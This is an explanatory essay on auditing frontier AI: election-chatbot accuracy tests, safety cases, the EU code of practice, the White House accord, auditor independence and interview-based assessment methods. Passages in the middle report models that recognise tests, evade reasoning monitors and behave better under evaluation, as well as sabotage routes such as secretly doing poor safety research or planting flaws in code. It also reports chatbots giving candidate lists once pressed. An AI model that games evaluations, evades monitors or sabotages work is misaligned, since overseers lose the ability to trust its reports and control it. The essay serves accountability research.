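Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a study that tested seven AI products on common Google searches about voting and candidates. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports that 13.9 per cent of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On these questions, one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten from ChatGPT.

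McQue (2026) covered the problem for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the study had used its API, the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

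Anthropic's objection was reasonable, because a company can add instructions, filters or a search tool to its website's chatbot that developers don't get automatically through the API. Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice. A test through the API could easily miss that change.

Testing a model through its API can give very different results from testing the chatbot that the public uses. Before German state elections in 2024, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested models and found that 45 to 60 per cent of the answers it got from Google's Gemini through the API were inaccurate. In a browser, the Gemini chatbot blocked nearly all election questions, so ordinary users would rarely have seen those errors. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*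 describes a similar dispute in the United States, in which Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later.

The nonprofit's reply answers the objection only if its comparison was large enough. Suppose it asked Claude 100 voting questions each way and got 33 wrong answers through the API and 22 on the web. A tester might call these results comparable because the difference is not statistically significant, even though the web version made a third fewer errors. Publishing the paired answers would let others judge. Anthropic could also help by listing the safeguards the API lacked.

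Errors that appear through the API still matter because people use apps that other companies build on it. A fair conclusion would state which version was tested and who uses it.

NPR also tested five chatbots, using three imaginary voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after NPR pressed them, often by saying that the user was "in a hurry". OpenAI replied that this was not how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent of US Claude conversations in a sample from one week in September. An outside auditor would need access to usage records to check that figure.

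### When a model recognises a test

Even tests of the right product can mislead if it behaves differently while being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for GPT-6.2 Astra. In passages quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

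Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tasks it classifies as tests and 5 per cent of the rest, and that it wrongly classifies a tenth of its real tasks as tests. The developer then releases a new version that differs only in recognising tests more often.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests it recognises | 60% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour in tests | 2.6% | 1.4% |
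| Misbehaviour in real use | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The test score improves by nearly half, but users see no improvement. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra may really behave better, but the signs of awareness make this result weaker evidence of that.

A model's remarks that it is being tested don't prove that it behaves worse in real use, because it can notice that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it would have anyway. Comparing runs with such remarks to runs without them won't settle the question, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the easiest to handle well, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

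White-box access allows a better experiment, in which researchers look for the internal activity that accompanies awareness of a test, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. However, the suppression may also disturb other behaviour.

Auditors can also examine real use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner under test conditions than on the road, as an example of a gamed test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring AI systems after release and to estimate the risk that the systems will exceed set limits. For a frontier model, this would require records of real conversations and incidents, which the company holds and has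 to keep private.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Someone has to combine these measurements into a judgement about whether a model is safe enough to use. One way to do this is to write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. A hazard analysis can identify the dangers that the case must address.

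In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It may be able to, but controls such as monitoring would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to try.
- Humans can't judge its safety themselves, but other AI advisers that they have good reason to trust say it is safe.

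The evidence an audit needs depends on the safety argument being assessed. A capability test can support the claim that a model is unable to do harm, but a claim about monitoring also depends on who reads the alerts, how many they get and whether anyone can stop the model in time.

Companies make similar arguments in their risk reports, usually with more open doubt. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning that the model might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", largely because it was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Because it didn't consider these claims sufficient on their own, it also examined specific routes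 to harm, such as secretly doing poor safety research or planting flaws in code, and considered what would prevent each one.

The tests could inform both claims, but no test result measures "moderately confident". Suppose it meant that each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that both were wrong would be 4 per cent if the claims were independent, but 20 per cent if one were wrong whenever the other was. The errors might be linked, because a model that could hide dangerous goals from its testers might also hide its abilities. A reviewer who checked only the test scores would miss this problem, which is in the reasoning that connects the two claims.

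Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a separate internal team to review the report. Both agreed with its overall assessment of the risk, but they doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements. This is more useful to a reader than a "pass" because it shows that the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not every reason for it. However, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument and did not conduct its own investigation of the company.

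Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that it was safe. An AI company that writes its report after choosing a launch date is under similar pressure to assume its system is safe. An auditor could check when the company wrote each draft, what changed, and whether anyone had argued that the system was unsafe.

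### Auditing the company

Several proposals would let outsiders examine the developer as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. Its contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products, so some contributors' employers could gain work from such assessments.

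In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed an open letter asking every frontier company to embed outside evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for these evaluators to examine the company's training, deployment, oversight, safeguards and serious incidents, as well as its models.

Interviews would be an important part of this work. Suppose a company publishes the results of 12 safety tests on a new model. An auditor interviews the engineers one at a time and learns that they had four days for testing, finished seven tests and reused the other five results from an earlier version of the model. Computer logs could confirm their account. Rerunning the seven finished tests would not reveal the reuse, and every published number might be correct for the version that was tested.

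Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, have built and tried a method that relies on such interviews. They call it assurance because it examines how people built a system as well as what the system does, and because it is meant to help them improve it at any stage. They reserve "audit" for checking results, usually after release, although many other researchers use the word for both. Their prototype has four parts:

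- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring
- interview questions for each group, including leaders, developers, users and the people the system affects
- a "maturity matrix", which describes good practice at each stage so that the assessor can rate the work against it
- a template for the final report, including recommendations

The assessor can use the interviews to check the chart. If the chart lists a manager as responsible for deciding when a model needs retraining, the assessor can ask that manager how they decide and then look for evidence that they did so. If two people each think the other is responsible, the assessor has found a problem that testing the model would not reveal.

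The team tried the method on two tools, one that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They concluded that the method could find problems specific to each system and work in different organisations, but that assessors needed flexibility and had to choose their timing carefully.

This evidence is early, since the researchers ran both trials of their own method and the experts could say only whether it looked useful. Kim and colleagues also don't try to show that better processes cause better results. Neither trial took place at a frontier developer. Staff there are likely to answer less freely, because they may know secrets worth billions of dollars and a critical report could delay a major launch. A trial at a frontier company should therefore test whether staff will report problems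 to an outsider, and whether the auditor can protect those who do.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding whether or not a company signs.

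The code's chapter on safety and security asks a company to do the following:

1. Write a framework that explains how it will assess and manage serious risks.
2. Identify the risks of each model. The list must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, modelling how harm could happen, estimating its likelihood and severity, and monitoring the model after release.
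4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set in advance.
5. Add safeguards, then report the assessment and the reasons for its decision to the EU's AI Office.

The estimate can be a number or a description in words. Under the code, companies should also gather information that doesn't come from testing the model, which could include interviews, surveys and community consultations. They should make clear who is responsible for each risk and promote a healthy risk culture, for example by protecting staff who raise concerns.

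The code's requirement for outside evaluators is narrower and concerns tests of the model. A company can do without them if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the code without an outsider interviewing its staff. The AI Office can still ask questions, but how well it scrutinizes a company depends on how many experts it has and how hard it presses for answers.

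### The White House accord

The United States has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading technology companies signed an accord with four layers of protection: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord is voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

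In early December, the White House and six of the companies agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, names the six companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

| What each company is to do | By when |
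|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee check compliance | End of January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also a problem, because an audit needs criteria and the companies may hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards have to exist. An auditor could help by checking whether those standards are strong enough, or could simply confirm next year that a company met standards it had written for itself. New York's hiring law has already shown that a "pass" means little when the criteria don't require a good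 result.

The auditor's published task is to "monitor model safety". That could include reading internal documents and interviewing staff, but a company could also interpret it as repeating some tests. The commitments reported so far don't specify what access the auditor will get or whether the findings will be public.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's clause on auditors a giant loophole. Schellman sells assessments of this kind, so Desai has an interest in stricter rules, but anyone can check the published commitments and see that the details are missing.

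State law may fill some of the gaps. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects certain employees who report dangers, but as passed it doesn't require an outside audit. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the states' groundwork and compares future AI auditors to the accountants who check companies' finances.

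### Organisational evidence or dangerous capabilities

Some people would rather auditors used their scarce time to measure what models can do. How well a company organises its safety team or keeps records doesn't change whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon after an expert has removed the safeguards. Capability tests are also easier to repeat and to compare between companies. Staff can rehearse for interviews, and a company may learn to produce excellent minutes without taking better decisions. Kim and colleagues assume that good processes lead to safer systems, but nobody has measured how strong that link is at a frontier developer.

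Auditors who test AI capabilities are already struggling to keep up. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Asking the same few experts to study office routines as well could put them further behind.

Supporters of organisational audits can reply that capability tests depend on the organisation. Someone has to choose the right version of the model, give the testers enough time and report bad results. Measurements also don't help if managers ignore them, as NASA managers ignored engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch.

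Auditors should rely more on evidence about the organisation as models become more capable. While a model is plainly unable to cause a catastrophe, good capability tests can provide most of the evidence that it is safe, and an auditor needs to examine the company mainly to confirm that the tests were genuine. Once a model has dangerous abilities, safety depends on security, monitoring and people's willingness to stop a launch, so evidence about the organisation becomes essential. The auditor still needs capability tests to know what the safeguards must withstand.

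### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* distinguishes external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom it does not hire. By these definitions, the White House accord provides for external auditors only. Kim and colleagues call anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system a third party, which could include an auditor on the company's payroll. A company that advertises a "third-party audit" could be using either definition.

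The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets stricter conditions. A frontier company should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should control what it publishes and disclose its methods, its access and the terms of the work. Companies should use several evaluators and let them disagree in public.

These conditions still let a company choose a friendly auditor and avoid inviting a critical one back. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. A company's choice of auditor can bias the results even when every auditor is honest. If five firms are equally careful but judge borderline evidence differently, and the company keeps hiring the most lenient, its reports will be more favourable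 than the five firms' average judgement.

Complete independence also has drawbacks. An outsider with no ties to the company will usually get only black-box access, and may spend weeks working out what an embedded evaluator could learn by asking an engineer. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Companies normally pay their financial auditors too, and public bodies such as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect those auditors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms cannot use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row.

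Frontier AI could adopt a similar arrangement, in which companies pay into a common fund and another body assigns the auditors. An industry standards body may soon be a candidate for that role. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed the idea in an essay, comparing the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. If the companies controlled the body's board, the conflict of interest would only move from the auditors to the body. A body with its own budget and the power to choose auditors, demand access and publish findings would remove much of a company's influence over who audits it.

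## Whether qualitative findings can be checked, compared and repeated

If an auditor interviews a dozen people at a frontier developer and reports that its safety testers had too little time, the company can reply that the auditor spoke to too few people, that the unhappy employees volunteered, that another auditor would have heard something else, and that no rule sets how much time is enough. It can add that the work was expensive and that the model has since changed. These objections are fair, but some have good answers, and several also apply to benchmark scores.

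### How many interviews are enough

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of the people an auditor could talk to. If the auditor picks *n* of them at random and everyone affected mentions the problem, the chance of hearing about it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

1 − *p* is the chance that one person is unaffected, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* people are unaffected. The table gives results for *n* = 22, the number of interviews in the study of people who build red-teaming datasets.

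| Share of people affected | Chance that at least one of 22 reports it |
|---|---|
| 30% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 20% |

Real interviews are less likely to reveal a problem, because not everyone affected will mention it. If only half of them would, the chance of hearing about a problem that affects 10 per cent of people falls from 90 to 68 per cent. Even if everyone spoke freely, the auditor would need 230 interviews to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 per cent of people.

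Small samples can show that a problem exists, but they are much worse at showing how common it is. One engineer with proof that the team skipped a safety test is enough to show that it did. Twenty-two interviews, however, are too few to estimate percentages well. If two of 22 randomly chosen interviewees report a problem, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 per cent. If nobody reports it, it could still affect one person in eight.

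In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) object to applying such formulas to most interview studies, because researchers usually choose their interviewees deliberately and someone who doesn't mention a problem hasn't denied it.

Auditors can sometimes find a problem more reliably by choosing whom to interview than by sampling at random. Suppose a scheduling tool causes trouble for 10 of a company's 1,000 employees, all of them among the 20 who work nights. An auditor who interviews 22 employees at random has a 20 per cent chance of reaching anyone affected. An auditor who interviews four of the night workers at random has a 96 per cent chance. But the second auditor can't use the sample to estimate how common the trouble is across the company, because it contains only night workers.

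A sample chosen for variety will still miss people who refuse to take part. Staff may refuse because they fear for their jobs or because they think everything is fine. An auditor can at least report who declined, look for former employees from the same team, and check documents that don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

### Knowing when to stop

Many researchers stop when new interviews add little or nothing, a point they call saturation, but often they have just declared that they reached it. Guest and colleagues propose a way to calculate it. The researcher counts the themes in the first few interviews, then the new themes in the next two or three. If the first six interviews produce 30 themes and the next two add one, the new information is 1 ÷ 30, or about 3 per cent. That meets a limit of 5 per cent but not a limit of zero. Readers can judge how strict the test was if they know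 which limit the researcher used.

*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined five studies of patients and health professionals, each with 30 to 70 online interviews. The first 15 to 23 interviews covered 90 per cent of the labels that researchers eventually used. New labels still appeared almost to the end, and about half of these late labels each applied to only one interview.

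Missing a remark that only one person makes hardly matters in a study of what patients think of a leaflet, but in a safety audit that person may be the only one who noticed a serious fault. The 90 per cent is also a share of what these studies found, and nobody knows what further interviews would have added. Saturation is reasonable evidence that an auditor has heard the common complaints, but weak evidence that no rare danger exists.

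### When two people read the same interview

One common check on a thematic analysis is for two people to label the same passages separately and compare the results.

Simple agreement can be misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two coders read 1,000 passages, and each attaches the label "fear of retaliation" to 20 of them, but only nine are the same. They agree on 978 passages, the nine that both labelled and the 969 that neither did. That is 97.8 per cent, but two people who each picked 20 passages at random would agree on about 961. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

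(978 − 961) ÷ (1,000 − 961) = 0.44

The same coding can have high percentage agreement but a much lower kappa. *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, a study of a teaching method, reports 97.85 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.41 for the same coding.

Whether 0.44 is good enough is a matter of convention. It counts as "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, which MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* describes as a common guide, but only as "fair" in UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025).

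Qualitative researchers disagree about whether coders should have to label data the same way. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, found that only about one in nine qualitative papers on how people use computers reported a statistic for agreement between coders. Some methods, such as reflexive thematic analysis, treat the researcher's own interpretation as part of the work. A lawyer and a nurse might read the same interview differently and both notice something important. Requiring them to agree could push them towards labels too obvious to dispute. Coders may also agree because a junior coder defers to a senior one, or because both make the same mistake.

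*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) acknowledges that measuring agreement between coders is controversial, but argues that it can make an analysis more systematic and easier to explain. Some studies add other checks. In *Lessons learned from concerned significant others*, a study of services for young adults addicted to opioids, at least two people coded a fifth of the transcripts, and two colleagues who had done no coding then reviewed every theme with its supporting quotations. *Identifying and resolving ethical challenges related to the enrollment of black individuals* calculated kappa separately for each theme and also sent participants a summary so they could say whether it matched their experience.

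Any of these checks can become a formality. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which analyses 919 publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, warns of this happening to reflexivity, the practice of examining how researchers' backgrounds affect their findings. Describing those backgrounds in a paragraph doesn't show how the researchers reached their conclusions.

How to check an audit finding depends on the claim. If an auditor reports that officers rejected 16 alerts, a second person with the same records should also count 16. If the auditor explains why officers accepted the others, a second person should be able to trace the explanation back to the notes and find the cases that don't fit, even if they wouldn't have thought of the same explanation. Fussey and Murray made this second kind of check possible by describing the Soho officer who rushed out to stop someone and turned out to be right.

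### Comparing what people say with what they do

Careful coding of interview answers can't correct an interviewee's mistakes, so auditors compare interviews with other sources. This works best when the sources would be wrong for different reasons. A second engineer who heard the same rumour as the first adds little, but comparing an engineer's account with a computer log can reveal errors in either.

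*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-week study of targeted online advertising. The study combined an ordinary audit of the algorithm with a "user audit", which changes what the system shows people and records how they respond.

1. In the first week, a browser extension recorded the ads that each participant's computer loaded, and which ones they viewed or clicked.
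2. Participants rated how much the ads interested them and how well the ads represented them, from 1 to 7.
3. In the second week, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads meant for a randomly chosen partner.
4. Participants rated the ads again, including some from each person's own set.

The researchers screened 5,600 people, of whom 1,310 signed up. They offered places to 600, choosing them to balance the group by race and gender. Of these, 402 completed the set-up and 244 finished the study.

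Participants rated their own ads 3.89 on average for interest and their partners' ads 2.74. For feeling represented, the averages were 4.10 and 2.77. This supports the industry's claim that targeting works, although even the targeted ads scored close to the neutral 4. But after a week of seeing their partners' ads, participants rated those ads about 17 per cent more interesting than before, while their interest in their own ads hardly changed. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of targeting may come from familiarity, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data.

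The drop in interest is large and statistically clear, but the evidence that interest then rose with familiarity is weaker. In the main statistical model of the ratings, the only significant change between the weeks was in how many ads people recognised, and the evidence for the rise in interest comes from follow-up comparisons. The size of the rise is also unclear, because 17 per cent of a rating just under 3 is about half a point, but the paper describes the increase as more than a whole point. No group kept its own ads for both weeks, so the study can't separate getting used to the new ads from other effects of time or of answering the survey twice. Participants clicked only 123 of about 315,000 ads, far too few to tell whether targeting leads to sales.

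The records revealed a weakness in what people reported. In the first week, participants said they remembered 21 per cent of the ads they had not seen in the monitored browser. They may have seen some on their phones, but part of this is probably false memory, which an interviewer without the records could not have detected. The surveys can't explain why interest rose. People may have begun to like the new ads or just stopped finding them strange, and interviews could have helped to tell which.

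### The same questions about metrics

A benchmark can also depend on a researcher's judgement, but that judgement is harder to see in a numerical score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a four-level framework from the social sciences to make it visible. They illustrate the levels by measuring how often a language model produces text that demeans social groups.

| Level | In this example | What could go wrong |
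|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by demeaning text | People disagree about what belongs |
| Systematised concept | Comparing women, people over 40 or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases, with one point for each comparison | The definition leaves out slurs |
| Instrument | Trained annotators, written guidelines and a procedure for adding up the points | Annotators misread the guidelines, or a software bug drops one kind of comparison |
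| Measurement | A total, such as 12 points in 1,000 replies | The replies don't resemble what users receive |

Construct validity depends on every step, including the definition. Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled people objecting that the definition leaves out a common way of demeaning them, calling them "inspirational". Adding it could reverse a result. Suppose that in 1,000 replies, model A makes ten of the listed comparisons and never calls a disabled person inspirational, while model B makes two comparisons and uses "inspirational" 30 times. Model B looks better under the original definition, but if "inspirational" also counts, it has 32 demeaning instances to model A's ten. Two annotators could agree on every reply under either definition, so a high kappa would not show which one to use.

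A separate written definition also lets more people take part. Someone with a disability can easily argue about whether "inspirational" belongs on the list, but would find it much harder to notice that the word is missing from a classifier's code. Consultation can therefore improve both metrics and interview studies.

Wallach and colleagues describe further tests to run once researchers have scores. Researchers can compare the scores with those from another instrument that measures the same concept, check that they don't just reflect angry language, and see whether they match users' complaints. They should also consider the effects of acting on the scores. For example, a developer that used them to suppress demeaning text might also block a disabled user's request for advice on writing about their own life.

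Many benchmarks measure a concept without first defining it clearly. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, rely on crowd workers without telling them precisely what a stereotype is, so some workers may count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others may not. Amsterdam's welfare model had a similar weakness, because it learned from investigators' varying ideas of what deserved investigation.

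Wallach and colleagues offer an argument with examples, and they don't claim that better measurement will lead to better decisions. But their framework is also useful for interviews and observation. For example, Fussey and Murray's "presumption to intervene" is a broad idea, but another team could define it as attempting a stop whenever officers disagree about a match, then count how often that happens in a different police force.

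### Pass marks and tools

An auditor can set a pass mark for an organisation by writing criteria that an observer can check. For example, the criteria might require the control room to decide whether a match is credible before anyone radios a description, or require that a named person have the power to stop a launch. It is harder to decide what share of staff must feel able to object, though the four-fifths rule in hiring is also a threshold that somebody chose.

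Audits of all kinds lack agreed standards. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), based on a survey of 152 people in or close to the field, found little consensus on how to design or conduct an audit. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* that only 7 per cent of those surveyed used a standardised framework for the whole process.

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, and collected 390 such tools. More than a hundred help measure a model's performance, but only two are specifically for qualitative analysis, and only two help auditors communicate their results. The search covered mainly English-language tools, and the numbers will have changed since it ended in September 2023. With so few tools for qualitative analysis, each team has to invent much of its own procedure, which helps explain why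 qualitative audits are hard to compare.

Technical auditors have more tools, but some still doubt their methods. One said they were "still not convinced of the validity" of some methods for monitoring and checking models. Another pointed out that altering inputs to test a model may produce combinations that no real user would have. The interviewees came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, so the interviews show that such doubts exist but not how widespread they are.

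### Cost, and systems that keep changing

Qualitative work is slow. Google's researchers visited Thai clinics over eight months, and a developer might now release several models in that time. But findings about an organisation can last longer than findings about a model. For example, if officers have a rule to stop someone whenever they disagree, new software won't remove that rule.

Technical audits go out of date as well. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, notes that current algorithm audits may be hard to reproduce and valid only briefly. The browser extension that swapped people's ads relied on Chrome features that Google had announced it would restrict, so another team might be unable to repeat the experiment. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that programs that collect data from websites "break all the time".

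Technical audits can also need a lot of manual work. One government auditor said that 90 per cent of the job was working out what the data meant and how to use it. Recruiting people can be cheap by comparison. Payments to participants in the advertising study, including those who dropped out, totalled about $11,000, not counting the researchers' time and the cost of building the software.

Researchers can make fieldwork easier to check later by keeping a record while developers are still making decisions. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, proposes an "ethnographic audit trail". Software already logs changes to code, and a researcher working inside the lab would add a dated account of why the developers made each important change, who influenced it and what alternatives they rejected.

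The idea came from about three months that Wu spent with an AI lab in Belgrade belonging to a foundation that trains diplomats. The lab was building a system to summarise international conferences. A linguist advised the developers to treat a conversation as questions and answers, and a debater advised them to divide answers into main points and supporting facts. But the foundation's lead reporter wanted to know what speakers had said that was new since previous years. Testing the finished summaries would require a standard for a good summary, and the trail would show whose standard the developers had adopted.

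Wu also saw a manager worry that the system's chatbot might mistake a politician's personal opinion for a country's official position. The manager described this as a performance problem and never as an ethical one, so an auditor who later searched the lab's documents for discussions of ethics could have missed it.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal as an audit method. Wu studied one small lab, where he was a paid intern and wrote some of the instructions for the summaries. He found that people with more programming skill got more access. This creates a conflict for auditors, who become less independent the more they help to build a system. New York's hiring law would disqualify an auditor who had done so. A large developer would also make many more decisions than one person could follow, so it would be more practical to keep such a trail for a few important ones, such as whether to release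 a model after a bad test, and to compare it with the software's own log.

### Interviews with language models

Language models could make interviews much cheaper and faster. In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of interviews its model Claude conducted with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. In that many interviews with randomly chosen people, a problem that affects one person in 1,000 would have about a 71 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 2 per cent in 22 interviews. A company could also repeat the same questions after each new release.

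A larger sample doesn't make people's accounts more accurate. About two thirds of the professionals interviewed described AI as mainly helping them with their work rather than doing it for them, while Anthropic's records of how people use Claude showed a nearly even split. The interviews and records covered different groups of people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone gave a false account, but it is a good reason to compare interviews with records, however many interviews there are. Employees may also be less willing to criticise their company to a chatbot if they think their managers can read the transcript.

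Models can also label transcripts, which is tempting for auditors with too much data to analyse by hand, a problem some described in interviews with Ojewale and colleagues. A model may give the same interviews almost identical labels twice, but it can repeat the same mistake each time. People should therefore label a random sample separately, including passages in which the model found nothing, and compare their labels with the model's. They should also keep the original transcripts so that others can reread them with different questions.

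Replacing interviewees with models is much riskier. The simulated patients in the British medical trial were a poor substitute for real people, probably because one model played them all. An auditor who interviewed 1,000 simulated employees might reach saturation quickly without learning anything about the real employees who work the night shift.
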